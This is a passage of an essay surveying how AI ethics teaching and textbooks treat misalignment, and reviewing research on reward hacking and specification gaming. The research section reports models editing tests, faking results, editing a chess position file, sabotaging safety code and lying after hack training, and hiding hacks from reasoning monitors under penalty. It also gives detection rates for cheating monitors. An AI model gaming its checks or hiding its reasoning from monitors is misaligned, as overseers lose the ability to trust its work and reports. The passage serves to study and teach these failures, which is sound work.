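A casual order lowers *a* and a costly robot raises *b*, and both make the circle wider. Repeating the order won't help, because Speedy can no longer take in new orders. When the engineers put in Speedy's path a chemical that could destroy it, the robot settles into a different route. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat. The First Law outranks the other two, so Speedy has to leave the circle and rescue him.

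Speedy's parts all work, and nobody has misused it. Its makers had a sensible reason to strengthen the Third Law, and Donovan's order was clear enough for a person, but the strengthened law and the order together produced behaviour that nobody wanted. A class could use the story to discuss why adjusting one priority in a system can have effects that only appear in unfamiliar conditions. This is an engineering problem that students can discuss without speculating about superintelligence.

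The story is less useful for teaching reward hacking. Speedy and the CoastRunners boat both go round in circles, but the boat does so because circling earns points, while Speedy is stuck between two rules. An instructor would also need the boat, or a case like o3's, to teach that concept.

### Malice and consciousness

Stories can also mislead students about why machines cause harm. In *Terminator 2*, a military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. A student might conclude that machines are dangerous when they become self-aware and turn against people. That student could then dismiss misalignment because today's systems show no obvious sign of self-awareness. They may also overlook a case like o3's, which can be explained without hostility towards the testers.

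People who teach with science fiction know that machines can do harm without malice. Goldsmith (2017), in *What's Hot in AI & Ethics*, lists "inadvertent evil" separately from intentional harm. The first is illustrated by Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which a machine told to make paperclips does so at the expense of everything else, and the second by Skynet. But both appear on a slide about the singularity, along with robot sentience and robot rights, so even inadvertent harm is grouped with far-future topics.

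One reply to the objection is that many fictional machines aren't malicious. The online explainer *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* points out that the AIs in *2001* and *Ex Machina* have tasks that seem beneficial or neutral. Fictional AIs that try to take over the world usually do so as a means to some other goal.

The film *Robot & Frank* supports this reply better than *Terminator 2* does. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) uses it as a case study. Frank is a retired jewel thief with dementia, and his children give him a robot whose top priority is his health. The robot tells Frank that its memory will be wiped if he doesn't eat well. It later admits that it said this only to coerce him, and that it doesn't care about its memory and knows it isn't alive. The robot also helps Frank rob his neighbours, because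 planning a burglary keeps him mentally engaged and physically active.

That is close to a textbook case of a misspecified objective, with no malice and an explicit denial of consciousness. The 2017 case study mostly asks whether the robot has violated a duty, whether it lacks practical wisdom and why theft is bad for society. But it also invites students to consider how engineers set up the robot's "goal structure", and a class that pursued this question could trace the burglary to the priority that led to it.

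*Addressing the Technical, Philosophical, and Ethical Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (Fink, 2018) describes a mainly technical AI course that used films. In one assignment, as Tuovinen and Rohunen describe it, students watched *I, Robot* to see what can happen when a machine applies Asimov's laws by strict logic, then discussed the roles of logic and emotion in ethical behaviour. The assignment doesn't present the machine as evil, but it could suggest that the machine goes wrong because it lacks emotion. An engineer would want to know which rule or priority produced the result and whether a different one would have prevented it.

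The Skynet case study in the 2017 article by Burton and colleagues shows how an instructor can correct a film's emphasis. They argue that the problem was Skynet's extreme power more than its intelligence, and ask which constraints would have ruled out a solution its designers hadn't anticipated. They also compare Skynet with the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove markets down. Those crashes may not have involved a misspecified objective, but the comparison directs students to systems that exist. Elsewhere in the article, they describe the singularity as a low-probability problem with very high stakes, and their main example of AI already doing harm is biased software.

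Little is known about whether students take the intended lesson from these stories. The accounts from the six institutions include course ratings and students' comments, but none describes a test of what students believed about why machines go wrong. In Chicago, about three-quarters of students reported more empathy or compassion for other people after the course.

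## What textbooks and curriculum guidelines say

A syllabus usually gives a topic a few words, but a textbook has room to explain it. Textbooks can therefore show whether students who read about machines with the wrong goal also learn how a machine comes to have one, which topic counts can't show.

Some books only describe what a misaligned machine might do, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Others explain why the behaviour arises. The CoastRunners boat, for instance, went in circles because that earned more points than racing. An engineer who understands this can look for the same flaw in other systems.

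The books below by philosophers mostly discuss scenarios or the values machines ought to have. The clearest explanations of how misalignment arises are in two books by computer scientists, one of which isn't an ethics book.

### Superintelligence as a story

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* (2020), a short introduction to the field from MIT Press, has 12 chapters. The second, "Superintelligence, Monsters, and the AI Apocalypse", runs to 20 pages, as many as the chapter on bias and eight more than the one on privacy. Despite this chapter's title and length, the book does more to play down fears of superintelligence than to raise them.

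Coeckelbergh argues that worries about superintelligence are ethically irrelevant for now because nothing like general AI seems close, according to a detailed review by Santoni de Sio (2021), *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, MIT Press, 2021*. The mathematician John von Neumann had already raised similar concerns in the 1950s. Coeckelbergh places these worries in a long tradition of stories about human creations. The Golem and Frankenstein's monster express a fear of technology out of control, and the *Epic of Gilgamesh* expresses the wish to live for ever. Ye's (2022) notes on the chapter, in *AI Ethics, Coeckelbergh*, also mention recursive self-improvement (an AI that keeps making itself more capable) and a "Frankenstein complex", the fear that a creation so unlike us will murder us.

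Burton and colleagues use stories in their textbook to help students notice ethical problems, while Coeckelbergh uses them to explain where a fear comes from. In an interview with the Social Trends Institute, he called science fiction a good starting point for philosophers but complained that far-future scenarios distract from surveillance, privacy, responsibility and bias.

Neither Coeckelbergh's argument nor Tuovinen and Rohunen's reasons for spending little time on superintelligence apply to systems such as the CoastRunners boat, which was pursuing the wrong objective years before Coeckelbergh's book came out. The premise that general AI is far away is also less plausible than it was in 2020.

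Coeckelbergh's explanation of reinforcement learning comes close to describing how misalignment can arise. A passage from the book on a student website, *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, compares the method to reward and punishment. Nobody tells the program which actions to take, and it learns which ones "yield reward". An instructor would need to add only that an action can yield reward without achieving what the trainer wanted.

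The chapters on present-day problems take a different direction. Santoni de Sio describes the chapter on responsibility as starting from two conditions for blaming people: they must control what happens and be in a position to know what they are doing. A driver may meet neither condition when a partly automated car crashes. Both conditions matter for misaligned systems too, since METR's testers did not intend o3's trick. They help decide who should answer for a machine's behaviour, but they don't explain why it behaved that way.

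Boddington's *AI Ethics: A Textbook* (2023) has more than 500 pages and numerous exercises. It relates AI ethics to regulation, religion and culture as well as technology, and one chapter pairs superintelligence with the future of work. Garrett and colleagues group the same two subjects under their "future of AI" category. The pairing suggests that superintelligence lies in the future, but a chapter title doesn't show whether students also read about existing systems that pursue the wrong objective.

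A University of Oxford page for an AI ethics project cites Boddington's recommendation of Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* as an introduction to the subject. The page contrasts the fear of losing control of a superintelligence with the view that such hypothetical worries distract from problems "already upon us". Students who learn the debate this way could easily miss that losing control of a system's objective is also a present problem.

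### Which values should a machine have?

Other philosophers write about value alignment, the project of making an AI system's values match those of people. Much of this work is about choosing the values rather than about misalignment, the problem that a machine may not act on the values chosen for it.

S. Matthew Liao's edited volume *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has 17 essays, many of them from a 2016 conference at New York University. In the review *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons recommends the book for courses. In one essay, Peter Railton proposes that machines should learn morality as children do, by observing how people act and respond and then adapting their own actions. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor object that observing people reveals what they prefer but not what is right or just. They want researchers to build machines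 with moral virtues instead.

In his essay, Steve Petersen considers how to give a machine its final values, which it pursues for their own sake. Even a silly final value is hard to state. Someone who wanted a machine to make as many paperclips as possible would need to specify whether staples count, and whether a clip too small to hold any paper counts.

Symons suggests that developers of language models are arguably already following Railton's advice. A model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers steer it towards the norms of polite society. Symons adds that choosing the training material is itself a moral decision, because a model that learns from the worst parts of the internet will pick up their racism.

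The o3 case shows why this kind of learning may not be enough. The model could identify faking its speed as contrary to what the user intended, but it did so anyway. Railton wants machines to adapt their conduct as well as their judgements, and this case is a reason to test the two separately. A class could discuss Railton's proposal at length without encountering this problem, because the proposal is about where a machine should learn its values, while o3's fault may lie in what its training rewarded.

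The volume also contains essays on the distant future. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn assume that superintelligence arrives and consider how governments should respond, for instance by sharing its wealth or controlling how digital minds copy themselves. Symons thinks some of these discussions rely on unrealistic predictions but defends them as "a kind of philosophical fable". Early modern philosophers used an imagined state of nature to think about government, and an imagined singularity could help people think about inequality or existential risk. This is a reasonable defence of speculation in a seminar, but it treats the machines as a device for thinking about policy, so students have little reason to examine how a real machine goes wrong.

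Symons's main complaint is that the volume neglects the present. The part on the near future covers unemployment, autonomous weapons and sex robots, but has no essay on privacy, bias, fairness or explainability. Symons also wanted more on technical solutions, such as differential privacy, but does not list reward hacking among the omissions. The essays mostly connect dangerous objectives with superintelligence. Neither they nor Symons's criticism would lead an instructor to teach misalignment as something that happens now.

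Alignment is more prominent in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a newer collection for classroom use edited by Sven Nyholm, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and John Zerilli. In a review of the book, Shea (2026) describes 29 contributions in eight sections, one of which covers value alignment and the dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety.

Kasirzadeh's chapter sorts value alignment into generic, formal and empirical types. It also distinguishes a perfectionist standard of success, which requires a complete match, from a satisficing standard, which requires only a good enough one. A coding model that cheats on one task in a thousand would fail the perfectionist standard, but it might pass the satisficing one if the tasks were unimportant and someone checked the results. Students could apply this distinction to current models.

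In the next chapter, Roman Yampolskiy uses thought experiments to suggest that aligning a superintelligent AI may be all but impossible. Even if he is right, that doesn't explain why much weaker systems already exploit flaws in how they are scored.

The paperclip machine, perhaps the best-known example of misalignment, also appears in this collection, but in the debate on moral status. Parisa Moosavi adapts it to argue that we have little reason to give moral status to an AI without feelings, however advanced it is. Its goal of making paperclips is "just as derivative" as the purposes people assign to any other artefact. A syllabus entry on paperclips is therefore not always a lesson on misspecified objectives.

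### Books that start from the objective

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard technical textbook, defined AI in earlier editions as the task of building systems that maximize expected utility, with programmers supplying the utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score). The fourth edition (2020) no longer assumes that the machine has a fixed objective and knows what it is.

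Russell and Norvig call the older approach "the standard model". They object that people can seldom write down everything they want. A self-driving car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage, because every road carries some risk. A sufficiently capable chess program whose only goal was winning might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power. The chess example is partly speculative, since no current program does this, but in both cases the system maximizes an objective without accounting for anything the objective leaves out.

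The book goes on to show how uncertainty about the objective could help. Suppose a machine has a plan whose value to its user is *u*, and the machine isn't sure what *u* is. It can act at once, which gives an expected value of E[*u*]. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can wait for the user, who will allow the plan if *u* is positive and switch the machine off otherwise. Waiting gives

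E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

so it is never worse than the other two options. For example, if *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the machine waits, the user allows the plan 60% of the time, and those plans are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

A machine that is certain about *u* gains nothing by waiting, which is why a fixed objective can be dangerous. The result assumes that the user judges the plan correctly and that asking has no downside, and it doesn't show how to make a large language model uncertain in the right way. Even so, students can change the numbers and see when the machine stops deferring, which they can't do with a story about Frankenstein.

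Russell has made a similar case to general readers. Clark (2020), in *Human Compatible by Stuart Russell*, describes the book's central problem as control, or how to build machines that achieve our objectives and not their own. An ethics instructor could assign the book to students who lack the mathematics for the technical version.

Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is meant for readers from many disciplines. It treats misalignment as "proxy gaming", in which a system exploits the gap between a measurable target and the real aim. The book illustrates this with present-day software, such as a recommender system that maximizes engagement whether or not its users benefit, and with scenarios about more powerful AI. Hendrycks discusses proxy gaming in a chapter on the safety of individual AI systems and deals separately with misuse and with competition between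 developers. The book also covers more speculative topics, including future catastrophes and machines that seek power.

Covington (2025), a book on computing ethics, has the heading "Agentivity and alignment" in a chapter on the risks of generative AI. Neighbouring headings include deepfakes, prompt injection and "Manipulation and threats", all of which concern chatbots that people already use. This placement suggests that the book presents alignment as a current problem, but the headings alone don't show whether the section explains how a system acquires the wrong objective.

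### Twenty-six engineering ethics textbooks

Many engineering students never use a book on AI ethics, but their programmes have to teach professional ethics and often do so from a general textbook. Adams, Pierrakos and Agasthya compared 26 such books in *How Good is Our Undergraduate Engineering Ethics Training?* (2024). Two coders drew up a list of 41 themes from the tables of contents and marked which books covered each one.

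The theme "AI & Computers" appeared in ten of the 26 books (38%). The researchers describe it as the moral consequences of creating and using AI, including accountability, transparency and possible social effects. None of their 41 descriptions mentions what an AI system optimizes or how its objective can differ from its designer's. The theme "Autonomy" covers respecting people's independence and letting them make informed decisions, not machines that act on their own.

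Two broader themes could include misalignment. "Safety and Risk" was in at least half of the books. "Engineering as Social Experimentation" covers the unforeseen effects of engineering choices, but few books included it. A lecturer could easily teach the CoastRunners boat example under either theme, but neither distinguishes misalignment from malfunction.

This is better evidence of how the books are organized than of what they contain. Some tables of contents list only chapter titles, while others include fourth-level headings, so the coders could have missed a passage on AI objectives in a book with a less detailed table. Adams and colleagues also left out books on particular disciplines, such as computer engineering, where such a passage would be more likely. The oldest book in the set dates from 1997. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that AI objectives were not a visible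 theme in general engineering ethics textbooks.

### Twelve hours of AI in CS2023

About once a decade, professional societies publish guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It divides the subject into 17 areas and labels topics "CS core" if every graduate must know them and "KA core" if they are recommended for deeper study of an area.

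Muzny and colleagues point out that these guidelines, known as CS2023, give AI 12 of the 270 CS core hours, or 4.4%. The AI chapter, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, divides those 12 hours as follows.

| Unit | CS core hours | Topics closest to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | Goal-based and utility-based agents, degrees of autonomy |
| Search | 2 | Specifying states, goals and operators |
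| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 | None in the CS core |
| Machine learning | 4 | Reinforcement learning, pitfalls of evaluation, "unintended consequences" |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | "Underspecified or ill-posed problems", human autonomy and oversight |

The chapter has no entry for alignment, reward hacking or misspecified objectives, but it contains most of the ideas students would need to understand them. Students learn that some agents pursue goals and others maximize utility, and they should be able to explain what can go wrong when someone misreports the results of evaluating a learning system. The faked speed of o3's program would make a good exercise on that point. However, the guidelines don't connect these topics, so an instructor could cover each one without considering an agent that maximizes the wrong thing.

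Some of the most relevant material is outside the CS core. Every student should hear what reinforcement learning is, but the overview of its methods is in the KA core. Policy gradients and inverse reinforcement learning are among the optional topics. Policy gradients adjust a system's behaviour to earn more reward, which can help explain how a system comes to exploit a bad reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward from examples of behaviour, and is one way to avoid writing the reward by hand.

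The three hours on applications and society are also crowded, since they have to cover at least one field of application, image generators, language models and six societal topics, from fairness to sustainability. If an instructor divided the time equally, each of the nine would get 20 minutes, and "Human autonomy and oversight" would have to share its 20 minutes with regulation and legal requirements.

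Norvig was on the committee for the AI chapter, so its members almost certainly knew about the textbook's criticism of fixed objectives. Perhaps they thought the idea too advanced for a 12-hour core, or expected instructors to raise it under "ill-posed problems". ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) quotes a reviewer with a different concern, who complained that the draft looked "very archaic" because nearly everything in AI was now deep learning, and that students who followed it couldn't get jobs in the field. The final chapter emphasizes neural networks more and urges teachers to keep up with new developments, which leaves them free to add misalignment themselves.

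The ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI guidelines give more time to ethics than to AI. "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" has 18 CS core hours and 14 KA core hours, twice the 2013 total. Its unit on social context covers the effect of computing on "safety of all kinds", including physical, emotional and economic safety. The guidelines also describe human agency and oversight as crucial when governments use facial recognition or policing software. Both topics concern how systems affect the people subject to them. The unit on professional ethics adds responsibility for correct, reliable and safe software, and the question of whether to build a product at all. A misaligned system could come up under any of these topics, but the three opening units, on social context, ethical analysis and professional ethics, don't mention misalignment by name.

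In its introduction to this area, the task force argues that graduates without training in moral philosophy tend to rely on their personal beliefs about what is right, and that this may have led to frequent unintended consequences, data breaches and software failures. Better ethical training might well have prevented some of these. It would help less with badly chosen proxies, because conscientious people choose those too, and nothing in the CoastRunners case suggests that the boat's developers needed training in moral philosophy.

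CS2023's advice on how to teach ethics is more promising. The task force wants ethical issues to arise naturally from technical material and says that relying only on a dedicated ethics course would be against the spirit of its recommendations. A class on reward design in a reinforcement learning course would fit this advice well. Security courses are another possibility, since one learning outcome recommended for deeper study is to predict "emergent behavior" in AI and machine learning. However, the same unit defines dependable systems as those that withstand errors, accidents and malicious adversaries, and a model that fakes a result because faking is rewarded doesn't fit neatly into any of those three categories.

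The guidelines are recommendations, and Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying them to its whole curriculum, so universities may teach subjects that CS2023 omits. But a department could follow the AI chapter closely and never schedule a class on misalignment.

### The books compared

Instructors have more freedom to choose books than to decide how to fill core hours. Which book they choose affects whether students get an explanation they can apply to a new system.

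| Book | Where misalignment appears | Heading or term | Examples | Mechanism or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coeckelbergh | Second chapter | Superintelligence, the "control problem" | Golem, Frankenstein | Scenarios, treated critically |
| Boddington | Possibly the chapter on superintelligence and work | Superintelligence | The chapter title doesn't show | The chapter title doesn't show |
| Liao's volume, as reviewed by Symons | Essays on moral machines and on the long term | Value alignment, superintelligence | Moral learning in children, government after superintelligence | Scenarios and proposals for teaching machines values |
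| Russell and Norvig | Opening chapter and the material on decisions | The standard model, value alignment | Car that stays in the garage, ruthless chess program | Mechanism, with mathematics |
| Hendrycks | Chapter on individual AI systems | Proxy gaming | Recommender systems | Mechanism, with some scenarios |
| Covington | Chapter on risks of generative AI | Agentivity and alignment | The heading doesn't show | The heading doesn't show |
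| Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's volume, as reviewed by Shea | Section on alignment, debate on moral status | Value alignment | Thought experiments, paperclip machine | Classification and scenarios |

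## Reward hacking and specification gaming: how they arise and what has been measured

The textbooks by Russell and Norvig and by Hendrycks trace misalignment to the objective a system pursues. Other researchers have put this explanation in mathematical terms, and since 2025 several teams have measured how often current models game their objectives.

A model tries many behaviours during training, and those that raise the proxy objective become more likely. If some behaviour raises the proxy more than doing what the person wanted would, training will favour that behaviour, because the proxy is the only information about the person's aim that training uses.

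### When optimizing a proxy can make things worse

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. One of its examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

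To state this in symbols, let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions. Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that the policy earns on average under the proxy, and *J*₂(π) the total under the owner's true aim. The proxy and the true aim are "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and leaves the owner worse off.

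An incomplete proxy can be safe. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no choice of rooms earns more than another under the proxy while being worth less to the owner. But this holds only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room on some days and skip it on others, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic every day earns 1 point a day under the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days out of ten earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

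Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy and a true aim are unhackable only when they rank all policies the same way or when one of them rates every policy equally. This result is relevant to language models because they choose their words with probabilities. If the system is limited to a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist.

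The definition concerns only whether a harmful switch is possible. Training may never make that switch, so the theorem doesn't mean that every imperfect proxy leads to disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) therefore compares the system with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and the system is reward hacking if it does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In the traffic example, that means longer total commutes than human drivers would have had. This definition is closer than the 2022 one to what most people would call a failure, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict.

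### A coding agent that can fake its tests

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests and nothing if it fails. Honest work passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 points on average. The agent can also special-case the tests, which means writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. This always passes, but a checker catches it with probability *d*, and the agent then loses *k* points instead of gaining one. On average, cheating earns

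(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × *k* = 1 − *d*(1 + *k*)

Honest work scores higher than cheating only if *d*(1 + *k*) is greater than 0.4. If an agent caught cheating loses its point and nothing more (*k* = 0), the checker has to catch more than 40% of the cheats. If the agent also loses 1 additional point (*k* = 1), catching more than 20% is enough.

Harder tasks need better checking because honest work earns less reward on them. Honest work earns more reward than cheating only if the checker catches a larger share of cheats than the table gives.

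| Honest work passes | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Never | Honesty never pays | 50% | 25% |

Now suppose the agent cheats in a share *q* of its attempts. Its average reward is

0.6 + *q*(0.4 − *d*(1 + *k*))

If the expression in brackets is positive, a higher *q* brings a higher reward, so training pushes *q* up. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent is conscious, intends to deceive anyone, or has a concept of a test.

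Training can only reinforce a trick that the agent sometimes tries. If the agent cheats in one attempt out of 1,000 on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't cheat in the first 1,000 attempts. A weak system may never find a complicated exploit. If a more capable system finds it early, training will reinforce it from then on.

A penalty can also teach the agent to avoid getting caught, since it can earn more that way as well as by cheating less. Suppose the penalty is 1 point and the checker catches half of the cheats. Cheating then earns nothing on average, and honest work earns much more. But if the agent learns a way to cheat that the checker catches only one time in ten, cheating earns 0.8 on average, which is again more than honest work earns.

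### The boat race and the list of examples

The CoastRunners boat is a real example of a proxy that looked safe but failed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that researchers included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed its score would reflect how well an agent raced. But the game awards points for hitting targets, not for progress around the course, so the boat learned to circle instead. The researchers had not tried to provoke this behavior, which arose in ordinary training, although only in a game.

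Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the account, suggested several remedies, including imitating human players and asking people to rate the agent's attempts. But human ratings are also a proxy. In a later experiment, people judged from a camera image whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object when it had not.

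That example comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had collected about 60 cases. In another, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. The learning algorithm was working properly, since it found an easy way to earn the reward, so Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the specification rather than the algorithm. They expect accurate specifications to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find loopholes that a worse one would miss.

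The list is good evidence that specification gaming happens in many kinds of systems, but it can't show how often. People contributed cases because they were striking, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

### Rates in tests of language models

The same mechanism can operate when the proxy is the cost of a patient's care or clicks on a news feed, but most recent measurements come from coding, where researchers can check exactly what a model did.

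METR reported in a 2025 post that o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger and more general set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could often read the code that calculated its score, which may explain much of the difference. METR had built both sets to measure ability, not to elicit cheating.

The chess experiments that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2025 were more artificial, because Palisade designed them so that the models had little hope of winning without cheating. Researchers told language models to win against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, without any suggestion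 from the researchers. Two older models did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* independently adapted the chess test and one of METR's tasks to compare five models. It found that o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. This supports the earlier results only modestly, because another language model decided what counted as a hack, using a single prompt.

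Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided such judgements in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, a correct function might return 2 when the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program that followed the instructions could not pass the altered tests, so every pass was a violation.

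OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks in a set based on large software projects, but only 2.9% in a set based on short programming problems. Sometimes it edited the tests, and other times it made the program treat any two values as equal or had a function count its calls and change its answer accordingly. Models from Anthropic mostly edited the tests, which is easier to prevent. When the researchers made the test files read-only, editing the tests stopped working but the other methods still worked.

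On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest instructions. On the larger projects, strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. A formal way to hand the task to a human reduced GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

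Some of the cheating under loose instructions may therefore have been a misunderstanding. One loose prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A programmer with the same instructions might have guessed that the tests mattered more. Misunderstanding is a much weaker explanation for the 54%, since those models had clear instructions to stop.

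Zhong and colleagues also tested whether other language models could detect the cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems, but 42% to 65% on the software projects. If a developer used the weakest monitor in training, with a penalty of 1 point, the table above suggests that its 42% detection rate would be enough for honest work to earn more reward than cheating on tasks that honest work passes 60% of the time. It would not be enough on tasks that honest work almost never passes, where the monitor would have to catch about half of the cheating.

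Specification gaming also occurs outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent can't reach its quarterly quota honestly, but it can log a colleague's sale as its own. In a data-entry task, one of the files that should describe the work is empty, and the scoring program checks only whether each answer has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

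Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. The researchers deliberately created all of these opportunities, and in two settings they told the model which wrong answer or bad action would score well. The results from those two settings are weak evidence of how often a model would look for a loophole on its own.

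### What training contributes

Tests of finished models don't show how specification gaming arises, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each consisting of an earlier version and one given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which makes sense if much of the training used coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect only greater ability, since some of the earlier models got stuck before reaching a point where they could cheat.

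*Steering RL Training* tracks reward hacking as it develops during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems. It could earn its reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The researchers left this loophole in deliberately, but they did not prompt the model to cheat or train it on examples of cheating. Through ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed, and it later cheated 79% of the time in evaluation.

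Reward hacking can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to hack, and it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. Nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project about 12% of the time.

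Anthropic gave the model hints about the hacks, so the study can't show how often a model would discover them unaided. The wider misbehaviour is more informative because it arose without such help. A model that learned to hack despite a strict ban during training went on to lie and sabotage more than one whose training instructions had allowed the hacks. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned to break rules in general, while the second learned only a trick for passing tests.

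*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any product. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to hacking fell by 61% during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

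Suppose the model committed 100 hacks in a period early in the run and left about 11 unmentioned. If hacks increased by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 126 in a similar period at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen slightly, from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that hacking was declining.

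In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the comparison covers only two runs. The result also fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent can avoid a penalty by becoming harder to catch.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

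Most of these studies cover one model at a time, but companies increasingly have AI agents build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, as in ImpossibleBench, and instructions that forbade cheating to pass it. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

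When agents based on one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Further experiments traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it.

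Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34%) still cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The agent may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or it may use the cheat because the code passes a test it couldn't pass honestly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first explanation. But 68% is still high given that the acceptance had been reversed, which supports the second.

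The habit of cheating lasted only under some conditions. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had disappeared.

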